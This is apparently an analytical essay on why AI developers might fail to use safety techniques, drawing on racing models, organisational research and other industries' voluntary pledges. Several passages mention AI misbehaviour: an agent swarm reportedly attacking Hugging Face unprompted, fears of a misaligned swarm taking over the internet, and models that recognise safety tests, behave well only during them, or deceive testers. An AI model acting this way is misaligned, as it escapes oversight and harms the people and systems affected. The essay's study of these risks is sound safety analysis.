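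The share alone cannot settle this, because capability research gains 95,000 extra researchers at the same time. The alignment work for each new system has to be finished before the system arrives. People may have to check some of that work, since a developer that doesn't yet know how to align an AI researcher cannot simply trust what it produces. How companies divide their staff today is good evidence of their current priorities, but weaker evidence that the same proportion would fail later. Some people who think the small share might be enough also say that a pause of even a few years at that stage would help a great deal, though they do not expect one.

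### Amodei's case for coordinated pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he proposes that developers improve their models more slowly, without stopping training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous systems, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to advance alignment.

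Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

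His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded assessors to check whether it follows the practices it claims to. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. A company can admit assessors without giving up much of its lead, but it would give up far more by limiting its speed alone, and Anthropic had already withdrawn a pledge to pause.

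Amodei says some coordination between companies is legally difficult and will need government support. Because legislation is slow, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Gan's model shows how much the second step might add. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen for the companies' joint benefit, extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one company kept to that limit, its rivals would slow down somewhat and the chance would fall to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction that the common limit achieves.

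These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common limit still reduces it, to about 4%, but the gain is much smaller. The result also depends on safety knowledge growing with time. If it did not grow, slower development would only lengthen the period of danger. A company that slowed down but did not spend the time on safety would therefore gain little protection.

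In this model, adopting safety techniques reduces risk by less than it could because companies respond to the lower risk by going faster. If every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing companies would also raise the share that goes to research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work and a common limit on research, it would fall to 4%.

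Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the industry needed to pace frontier development and that his company would also admit embedded assessors. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would give outsiders more time to prepare for a release, but developers could still use the withheld models to build stronger ones.

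Critics also question Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race to the bottom but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to go public. A limit on all companies could protect Anthropic's lead, but the limit could still be necessary.

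Governments may be a bigger obstacle. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he would limit how long democratic countries could wait for others to join.

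Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from November, calls for legislation that would include speed limits. He also describes a "race to the top" in hiring. When a responsible practice leads a recruit to choose Anthropic, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account, but a technique could plausibly spread this way without a rule, at least if job candidates care about it.

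Amodei admits that this influence works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race and that even its best safety practices are badly inadequate. On that view, rivals who copied Anthropic would still be unsafe and would also be moving faster.

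### Every developer, or only the leading few

Which developers need a safety technique depends on the danger it addresses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the risk comes from the most capable system, so a firm that is behind adds no danger until it catches up, however careless it is. This assumption suits a danger that begins at a certain level of capability, such as a system that can escape its developer's control. The few leading developers would need the technique first, and the others would need it when they reached the same level. If the leaders slow down, the others will catch up sooner, so an agreement among the leaders would soon have to include the others.

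In Gan's model, every company's systems add to the risk, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all the companies. Misuse is similar, because a criminal can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. A technique against misuse therefore has to reach every developer whose model is capable enough to do the harm.

The chance that every developer uses a technique properly falls quickly as the number of developers grows. If each has a 77% chance, as in the earlier example, the chance that all do is 46% for three developers and less than 10% for ten. Alberto thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Both may be right, because far more developers can reach a given level of capability than can reach it first.

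Amodei also believes that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If so, the leading developers could protect people even from companies that never adopt the technique. But this works only while careful developers have systems strong enough to defend against those built carelessly or misused, which limits how much careful developers can slow down alone.

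## The view that organisations miss their own goals for internal reasons

An AI developer could fail to use a safety technique that works even if its leaders sincerely want safety and fear no rival. Leaders leave tasks such as reading a monitor's alarms to their staff, whom they direct through rules, targets and promotions and whose reports they rely on. Each of these can turn people's work away from what the leaders want. The research behind this view comes mostly from government offices, schools, factories and spaceflight, so it suggests what to look for in an AI company but does not prove that AI companies fail in the same ways.

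### Rules that push out their purpose

The sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An organisation needs its staff to act predictably, so it rewards them for keeping strictly to the rules. Over time, they come to see keeping the rules as a duty in itself, and they apply a rule even in unforeseen cases where it defeats its purpose. The strictness that usually makes the organisation work well therefore causes these failures.

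Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American citizenship required five years' continuous residence, and officials ruled that Balchen had interrupted his by going to Antarctica, although he went with an American expedition. The officials were neither lazy nor dishonest. Merton also thought that officials with secure careers and shared interests tend to defend those interests against the public they serve.

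Suppose a safety framework lists ten tests that a model must pass before release. If goal displacement has occurred, the paperwork will be complete, and staff will know which rule each test satisfies but not which result would make them stop a release. A danger outside the ten tests will go unreported because no form covers it. Merton argued from examples and did not measure how often goal displacement happens. He attributed it partly to pensions and promotion by seniority, which matter less in a young technology company than in a ministry, so the effect may be weaker at AI developers.

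### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr described an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. Managers judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers complained about underpayments and not overpayments. Staff also had a target for paying claims within two days, which discouraged them from writing to a doctor to check the details. New employees soon learned the unofficial rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

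An AI developer would make the same mistake if it judged its safeguards by users' complaints, because users complain when a model refuses a harmless request but not when it helps them with a crime.

Kerr blamed such reward schemes partly on managers' liking for simple numbers and visible behaviour. He also allowed that some managers are hypocrites, who reward what they really want and only claim to hope for something else. A poor reward system is therefore not evidence that leaders are sincere. A company with this problem would praise and promote people who launch products but give no credit to someone who delayed a launch for a good reason.

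Later writers disagreed about how much rewards explain. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the accounting research since Kerr for reducing the reward system to bonus plans and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) argues that making the organisation wholly responsible for goodness asks the impossible of organisations and demeans the people in them. This objection has some force in AI, where some researchers do safety work because they believe in it. But a company that relies on their conviction will get less safety work when they leave.

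### The multitask problem

Economists have a more exact account of why a reward for one task can damage another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides their attention between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The employee will do some work without a bonus. But if the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the employee gives up bonus pay by spending time on the unmeasured one.

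If we ignore the employee's dislike of an uncertain income, their formula for the best bonus comes to

best bonus = V − d × U

Here V is the value to the company of one more hour of measured work, U is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and d is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra hour of measured work displaces.

In an invented example, an engineer spends 20 hours a week on new features and 20 hours investigating a monitor's alarms, but the company counts only the work on features. An hour on features is worth $100 to the company, and an hour on alarms is worth $200 because it sometimes prevents an expensive failure. For every $10 the company adds to the hourly bonus for features, the engineer spends five more hours on features and four fewer on alarms.

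| Bonus per hour on features | Hours on features | Hours on alarms | Value of features | Total value before pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| $10 | 25 | 16 | $2,500 | $5,700 |
| $20 | 30 | 12 | $3,000 | $5,400 |
| $40 | 40 | 4 | $4,000 | $4,800 |

With the largest bonus, the output managers can see doubles, but the total value of the engineer's work falls by a fifth. Since d is 0.8 and an hour on alarms is worth $200, the formula gives a best bonus of 100 − 0.8 × 200 = −$60, so the company should pay no bonus. If an hour on alarms were worth only $50, the best bonus would be $60. A company that has never measured the value of investigating alarms cannot tell whether it should pay a bonus, and the bonus will look like a success in its figures.

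Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a stricter case, in which the employee has no preference about how to divide their time between the tasks and the unmeasured task is essential. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task then leads the employee to spend all their time on it, so the best contract is a fixed wage.

They suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. This is an argument for a separate safety team whose pay does not depend on launches. Dividing the work is less effective for safeguards that product engineers must build into their own systems, because the company cannot give that work to anyone else. Safety staff who own shares in the company may also still be rewarded for its commercial success.

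The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits their theory but is indirect, because it concerns how companies arrange work rather than how much unmeasured work goes undone. For example, electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. A better test would compare similar teams inside an AI company. If the multitask problem is serious, teams with large rewards for speed will leave more alarms unexamined than teams on fixed pay, even if both say they care equally about safety.

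### Policies that nobody carries out

An organisation may adopt a safety policy mainly because respectable organisations are expected to have one. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how this leads to decoupling, a gap between formal procedures and actual work. Laws, professions and public opinion favour certain offices, programmes and procedures, and an organisation that has them gains trust and resources whether or not they improve its work. But the procedures often conflict with daily work or with each other, so the organisation keeps them formally, lets staff work in whatever way is practical, and avoids close inspection, which would expose the conflict.

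Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. Outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies contribute to the problem, because they often accept credentials and vague goals at face value. Meyer and Rowan do not regard all this as fraud, since employees often work hard to make things run smoothly, and trusting them may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts.

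The theory applies best where outsiders find the product hard to judge. A company whose customers can easily judge its work has to coordinate that work closely. A frontier developer is in both situations, because its customers can judge a model's usefulness much better than its safety. We should therefore expect it to manage capability tightly and safety loosely. We should also expect safety frameworks across the industry to look more alike than the practices behind them, and managers to resist inspection even when they believe they have nothing to hide. A refusal to admit outsiders is therefore not proof of bad faith.

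*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) tested a version of this idea on share buy-backs, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. In the late 1980s, large American companies were under pressure to show that managers served shareholders, and announcing a buy-back programme was one way to show it. American companies had announced more than $1 trillion of buy-backs since 1987, and were adopting about 100 programmes a month in the last two years of that period. Share prices usually rose after an announcement. But a programme specified how many shares the company planned to buy, not when, so managers could announce one and then buy few shares or none.

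The researchers followed large American companies over six years and examined how fully each carried out its programme to buy back its own shares. They expected companies to do less of what they had planned where the chief executive had more power over the board, because managers keep control of money that isn't spent on shares. The results supported this. Companies were also more likely to leave programmes unfulfilled when powerful people in them knew, from experience or from contacts elsewhere, that this was possible. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that a company's share price could rise when it announced a policy and stay higher even if the company did not carry it out.

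If the same holds for AI, safety promises without dates will be the least reliable, particularly at companies whose boards cannot stand up to the chief executive. If one company breaks a promise without penalty, others may also learn to do the same. However, the managers in this study benefited when the policy was not carried out, so it is weak evidence about leaders who want the policy to succeed. A company may also have a good reason to stop buying shares, such as a rise in their price.

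Interviews can help distinguish deliberate gaps between policy and practice from accidental ones. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies for different reasons. Managers who knew much more than outsiders did so deliberately, in line with what they saw as their interests. When outsiders wanted incompatible things, gaps emerged unplanned and depended on how far managers agreed about what was going on around them.

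Frontier developers meet both conditions, since outsiders know little about their internal practices, and customers, investors and governments want different things from them. Deliberate gaps are likely to appear mostly where they save the company money and outsiders cannot see them. Accidental gaps are likely to be more scattered. For example, one team might run a monitor carefully while another does not know that the policy applies to it.

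### Practices that do not serve their goal

A company can also do everything its policy requires and still not achieve the policy's goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling, to distinguish it from the policy–practice decoupling seen in the buy-back programmes. They argue that means–ends decoupling is now more common and does more damage, because organisations face growing pressure to do what they announce.

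Suppose a developer promises to test every model for dangerous behaviour and does so carefully. If the model can recognise the tests and behaves well only during them, the developer has kept its promise without protecting anyone. An auditor who checked only whether the tests took place would report full compliance.

Where it is hard to know whether an activity achieves its goal, Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling to make an organisation's internal structure more complex, keep the organisation constantly reforming itself, and often divert resources from its main goals to monitoring and evaluation. In an AI company, this might mean a growing safety department and frequent new versions of the safety framework, though nobody could say how much risk any of this removes.

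Stricter enforcement can fix policy–practice decoupling but make means–ends decoupling worse, because inspectors find uniform rules easiest to check, while staff who do not fully understand a new model need freedom to change their tests. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), which is about corporate social responsibility, calls for research on how companies' activities affect society and the environment, not only on whether companies carry them out. Waiting for rare AI disasters would be a bad way to learn whether safeguards work. A developer could instead plant a known failure, such as a model trained to sabotage code, and see whether its safeguards catch it.

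### Drift under pressure

Even a safeguard that works when a company introduces it can weaken over time. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overwork. Together these pressures push the work towards the safety boundary, which people often cannot see until they cross it.

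Several layers of protection can make that boundary harder to see. If a factory has three safeguards and somebody stops maintaining one, nothing happens, so the shortcut seems harmless. People elsewhere may be neglecting the other two for their own reasons, and an ordinary mistake can then cause a disaster. If three independent safeguards each miss one failure in ten, all three miss one in a thousand. If deadline pressure makes each miss half, all three miss one in eight.

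Rasmussen attributed disasters including Chernobyl and the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to this kind of migration rather than to a coincidence of unrelated errors. The ferry left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Its owner had turned down requests from its captains for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut.

He doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people under pressure would use them up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. In an AI company, drift would appear as a series of small changes, each with a sensible reason. The company might shorten a test period for one launch, raise an alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, or make a temporary exception that never ends. These changes should be more common just before deadlines.

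Rasmussen's model explains accidents better than it predicts them. After a disaster, investigators can almost always find a history of shortcuts, but many organisations with similar histories have had no disaster. Records that a developer keeps before anything goes wrong, such as a log of every exception to a safety rule, would therefore be much better evidence of drift than a history put together afterwards.

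### How NASA came to accept a damaged seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas in the morning cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

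The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's managers had largely followed the agency's own rules, and that the fatal decision was the last in a long series:

1. The engineers designed the joint on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the seals.
2. In 1981, a seal came back from the second shuttle flight with some damage.
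3. They investigated, calculated that a seal could lose more material and still work, and formally accepted the risk.
4. The shuttle flew again safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement.
5. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. In 1985, gas burned through a main seal and damaged the backup, and they again found reasons to continue.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from what a design should do becomes expected after repeated reviews. She gave two other causes: staff had come to see money and schedule pressure as a normal part of engineering, and the division of work left senior people with only short summaries of the evidence. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers could not support their fears with the kind of numbers NASA's rules required, so the rules favoured launching.

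Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan made too much of culture and too little of power. He argued that managers under pressure overruled engineers who could see the danger. A written warning from July 1985 supports this. In it, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said that the seals could kill people, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. In Vaughan's account, though, the engineers had kept accepting the risk for earlier flights, and their advice on the night before the launch was inconsistent with those earlier decisions.

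Normalised deviance is also difficult to recognise in advance, because engineers often discover that a part behaves differently from its design and correctly decide that it is still safe. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had accepted damage from falling foam for years, looks like another case of normalised deviance. The official investigation drew on Vaughan's ideas, but she helped to write its report, so its support for them is not fully independent.

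Vaughan's and Perrow's explanations imply different internal records at an AI company. Suppose a model deceives its testers in 1% of trials and the developer releases it without visible harm. On Vaughan's account, reviewers would compare a later model's 2% with the 1% they had already accepted, and most of them would sincerely think it safe. On Perrow's, the files would show that staff objected clearly and managers went ahead anyway. A limit that nobody can change after seeing the results would help against the normalisation Vaughan describes. If managers are overruling objections, staff need someone outside the chain of command to hear them.

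### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and a company that ran a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes the carriers. Aircraft land on a short, crowded deck, and many of the crew are young and soon leave for other posts. Most theories predict frequent accidents in these conditions.

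The researchers found that several practices made accidents rarer. The crew trained constantly, and several people checked each important step. During busy periods, decisions passed to whoever knew most about a problem, even if their rank was low. A junior sailor who saw a danger could stop a landing.

Carriers also rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony. Unlike Kerr's insurance company, the carrier rewarded the behaviour its leaders wanted, even though the sailor's report was expensive and embarrassing.

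Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the optimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) against the record of the American nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found many near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an air base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Sagan also found that people had hidden or played down such events, which made them harder to learn from. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations achieved good safety records and had never claimed that their methods guaranteed safety.

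Others doubt that most companies could reproduce the conditions. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson and her co-authors argue that air traffic control is safe partly because its design keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. They also point out that aircraft carriers can put safety ahead of other aims more easily in peacetime than in war. Navies and air traffic services also don't have to compete for customers.

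Frontier developers lack several of these advantages. A carrier crew sees within seconds whether a landing has gone wrong and can practise the same landing thousands of times. AI developers may never notice that a model has misled them, and they replace their models often. Commercial companies can still adopt safety practices. Nuclear operators in the United States are businesses, though they compete less than AI developers do, and they set up a system of inspecting one another. Hospitals have borrowed methods from aviation, such as checklists for surgery.

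A developer that resembled a high-reliability organisation would have a record of junior staff delaying releases, and those employees would still be there and doing well. It would investigate small failures as seriously as public ones, and it might receive more reports of near-misses as its safety improved. A company could immediately give its staff the right to stop a release, but they would need much longer to gain the experience to know when to use it, especially if each new model fails in new ways.

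## What firms in other industries did with their voluntary pledges

Companies in many industries have made public pledges that they can break without penalty, and researchers disagree about whether such pledges change what the companies do. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes both positions. Many economists argue that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without doing the work. Other scholars reply that formal punishment may be unnecessary, because members can shame laggards, come to share new values and teach one another better methods.

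### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering matters from pollution to emergency planning.

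The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

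King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, across 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They used the emissions data that plants must report to the government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products. In their main model, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after the programme began, non-members improved faster than before while members improved at about the same rate.

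Companies chose whether to join, which makes this comparison difficult to interpret. Members tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their line of business. If some joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, they would have improved slowly whether or not they joined. King and Lenox ran a second model that controlled for all differences between companies that stayed constant over time, and the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, this model's estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

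Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and predicted each company's membership from facts that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. In one of their examples, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and membership would also cover its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no other reason to change its behaviour in Louisiana, so any change there is probably due to the programme.

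One study found that plants owned by firms in a voluntary programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the relative increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

This method fails if a company cleans up one plant and then uses the same equipment or knowledge at its others. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by the same researchers, covered 2,735 plants, measured pollution per employee and found no significant average effect. Its estimate ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution by a meaningful amount.

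Membership might increase pollution if regulators watch members less closely, or if companies treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up. King and Lenox add that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. None of these studies tested which explanation is right.

The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimated reduction was only about a fifth as large.

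The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense if companies keep the promises that serve their own interests. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and make the news, but routine emissions rarely do either. Responsible Care was also a response to an accident, so managers may have taken its safety codes more seriously than its pollution code.

### Outside certification

The association announced a reformed programme in 2002, and certification by outsiders became compulsory from 2005. According to King's account, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), the industry also designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that did not comply. Before the change, according to Quality Digest, some people objected to the cost and to yet another audit, and some argued that management systems had not been shown to improve performance.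 Most members expected the systems to improve it.

Compulsory third-party certification seems not to have reduced members' emissions or accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory. They found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents.

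King is more hopeful, citing research that suggests members had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But that research was published in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it is little evidence of what certification achieved.

Other forms of outside inspection could still be useful despite these results. The reformed programme was built around management systems, and a company can have a good system on paper without polluting less (the means–ends decoupling described earlier). The studies also cannot separate the effect of the threat of expulsion from that of certification, because both were part of the same reforms.

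### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that regulated itself successfully. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the companies' belief that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They also had a direct financial stake in one another's safety, because American law makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

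INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant in several ways:

- **Inspection.** Teams that include experts from other nuclear companies review every American reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.
- **Peer pressure.** Chief executives receive the results in person. The plants get numerical grades, which INPO keeps from the public but which can embarrass a chief executive in front of others in the industry.
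- **Insurance.** James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons it works, since a poor grade can raise what a company pays.
- **Escalation.** Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe how INPO can take a problem to a company's board, and how its pressure can lead to new leadership or the shutdown of a plant.

Some members challenged INPO during its first five years. The industry responded with a review by senior executives, which gave INPO more authority. The economists' argument would lead us to expect the opposite, since INPO could embarrass the companies.

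INPO also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a reactor. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

In Rees's account, peer pressure changed the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania only after the regulator had closed the plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, criticised the plant for years, but the owner did little. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner that its management was still failing, and the company's top executives soon left.

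American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one per reactor a year by the end of the 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and a reactor that runs without interruption earns more money. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out that when nearly every company joins a programme at once, researchers have no non-members to compare with members. The statistical evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

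INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*, by a longstanding critic of the industry, argues that companies' own assessments cannot replace government inspections. INPO now works closely with the NRC, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety. This may help them share information, but it makes INPO less useful as an independent check on the NRC.

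Other industries may find INPO difficult to copy. It had only 27 members at one recent count, and King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between nuclear companies. A company that spent more on safety was therefore unlikely to lose customers to a careless rival. The White House commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for oil companies, but only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

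### Emissions targets that came due in 2020

Corporate climate targets are easier to check than the Responsible Care codes because most contain a number and a date. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined what happened to emissions targets that ended in 2020. The 1,041 companies in their study had reported their targets to CDP, which runs the largest system for climate disclosure. The study included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or its emissions from purchased energy. On average, companies had promised a cut of about 24%.

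| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on the target | 320 | 30.7% |

The companies in the last row were still reporting to CDP but had stopped mentioning a target they had not yet met. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, the Finnish national airline. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

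Dropping a target did not always mean failure. Some companies replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, and this group as a whole cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets. But among companies whose dropped targets were for total emissions, which allowed the researchers to work out the results, 63% would have missed them. If the same proportion held for all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 28% of the companies in the study failed, more than three times the share that reported failing. The pandemic explains few of the dropped targets, because only 15% disappeared in 2020.

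The press reported the failures of only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and the researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared. Companies that missed their targets had no significant share price reaction, fall in environmental ratings or increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. But their environmental ratings and the tone of their press coverage had improved when they first announced the targets, so a company could benefit from making a pledge and face little penalty for missing it.

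Companies that admitted missing their targets may have done worse than those that did not. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed their targets, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. All three companies that the press covered were among those 26. Two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, had share returns about 4% and 6% lower than expected in the days around the coverage. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage caused the lower returns, but they suggest why a manager might prefer to say nothing.

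The 61% success rate is based on companies' own reports. It also doesn't show how much the targets changed companies' behaviour, because every company in the study had a target. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) comes closer to measuring that change. Among 1,972 large companies, the number with a pledge to reach net zero emissions, usually by 2050, rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. The researchers compared companies before and after they pledged, and used similar companies to estimate what would have happened without the pledge.

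The study found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. Most estimates pointed towards lower emissions but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Companies did improve some of their more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before the pledge, as we would expect if companies tend to make pledges when they are already changing course. The effects of a pledge for 2050 may also be too slow for this kind of study to detect.

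### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement on the purpose of a corporation, issued by their lobbying group, the Business Roundtable. They committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement included no targets, dates or means of enforcement.

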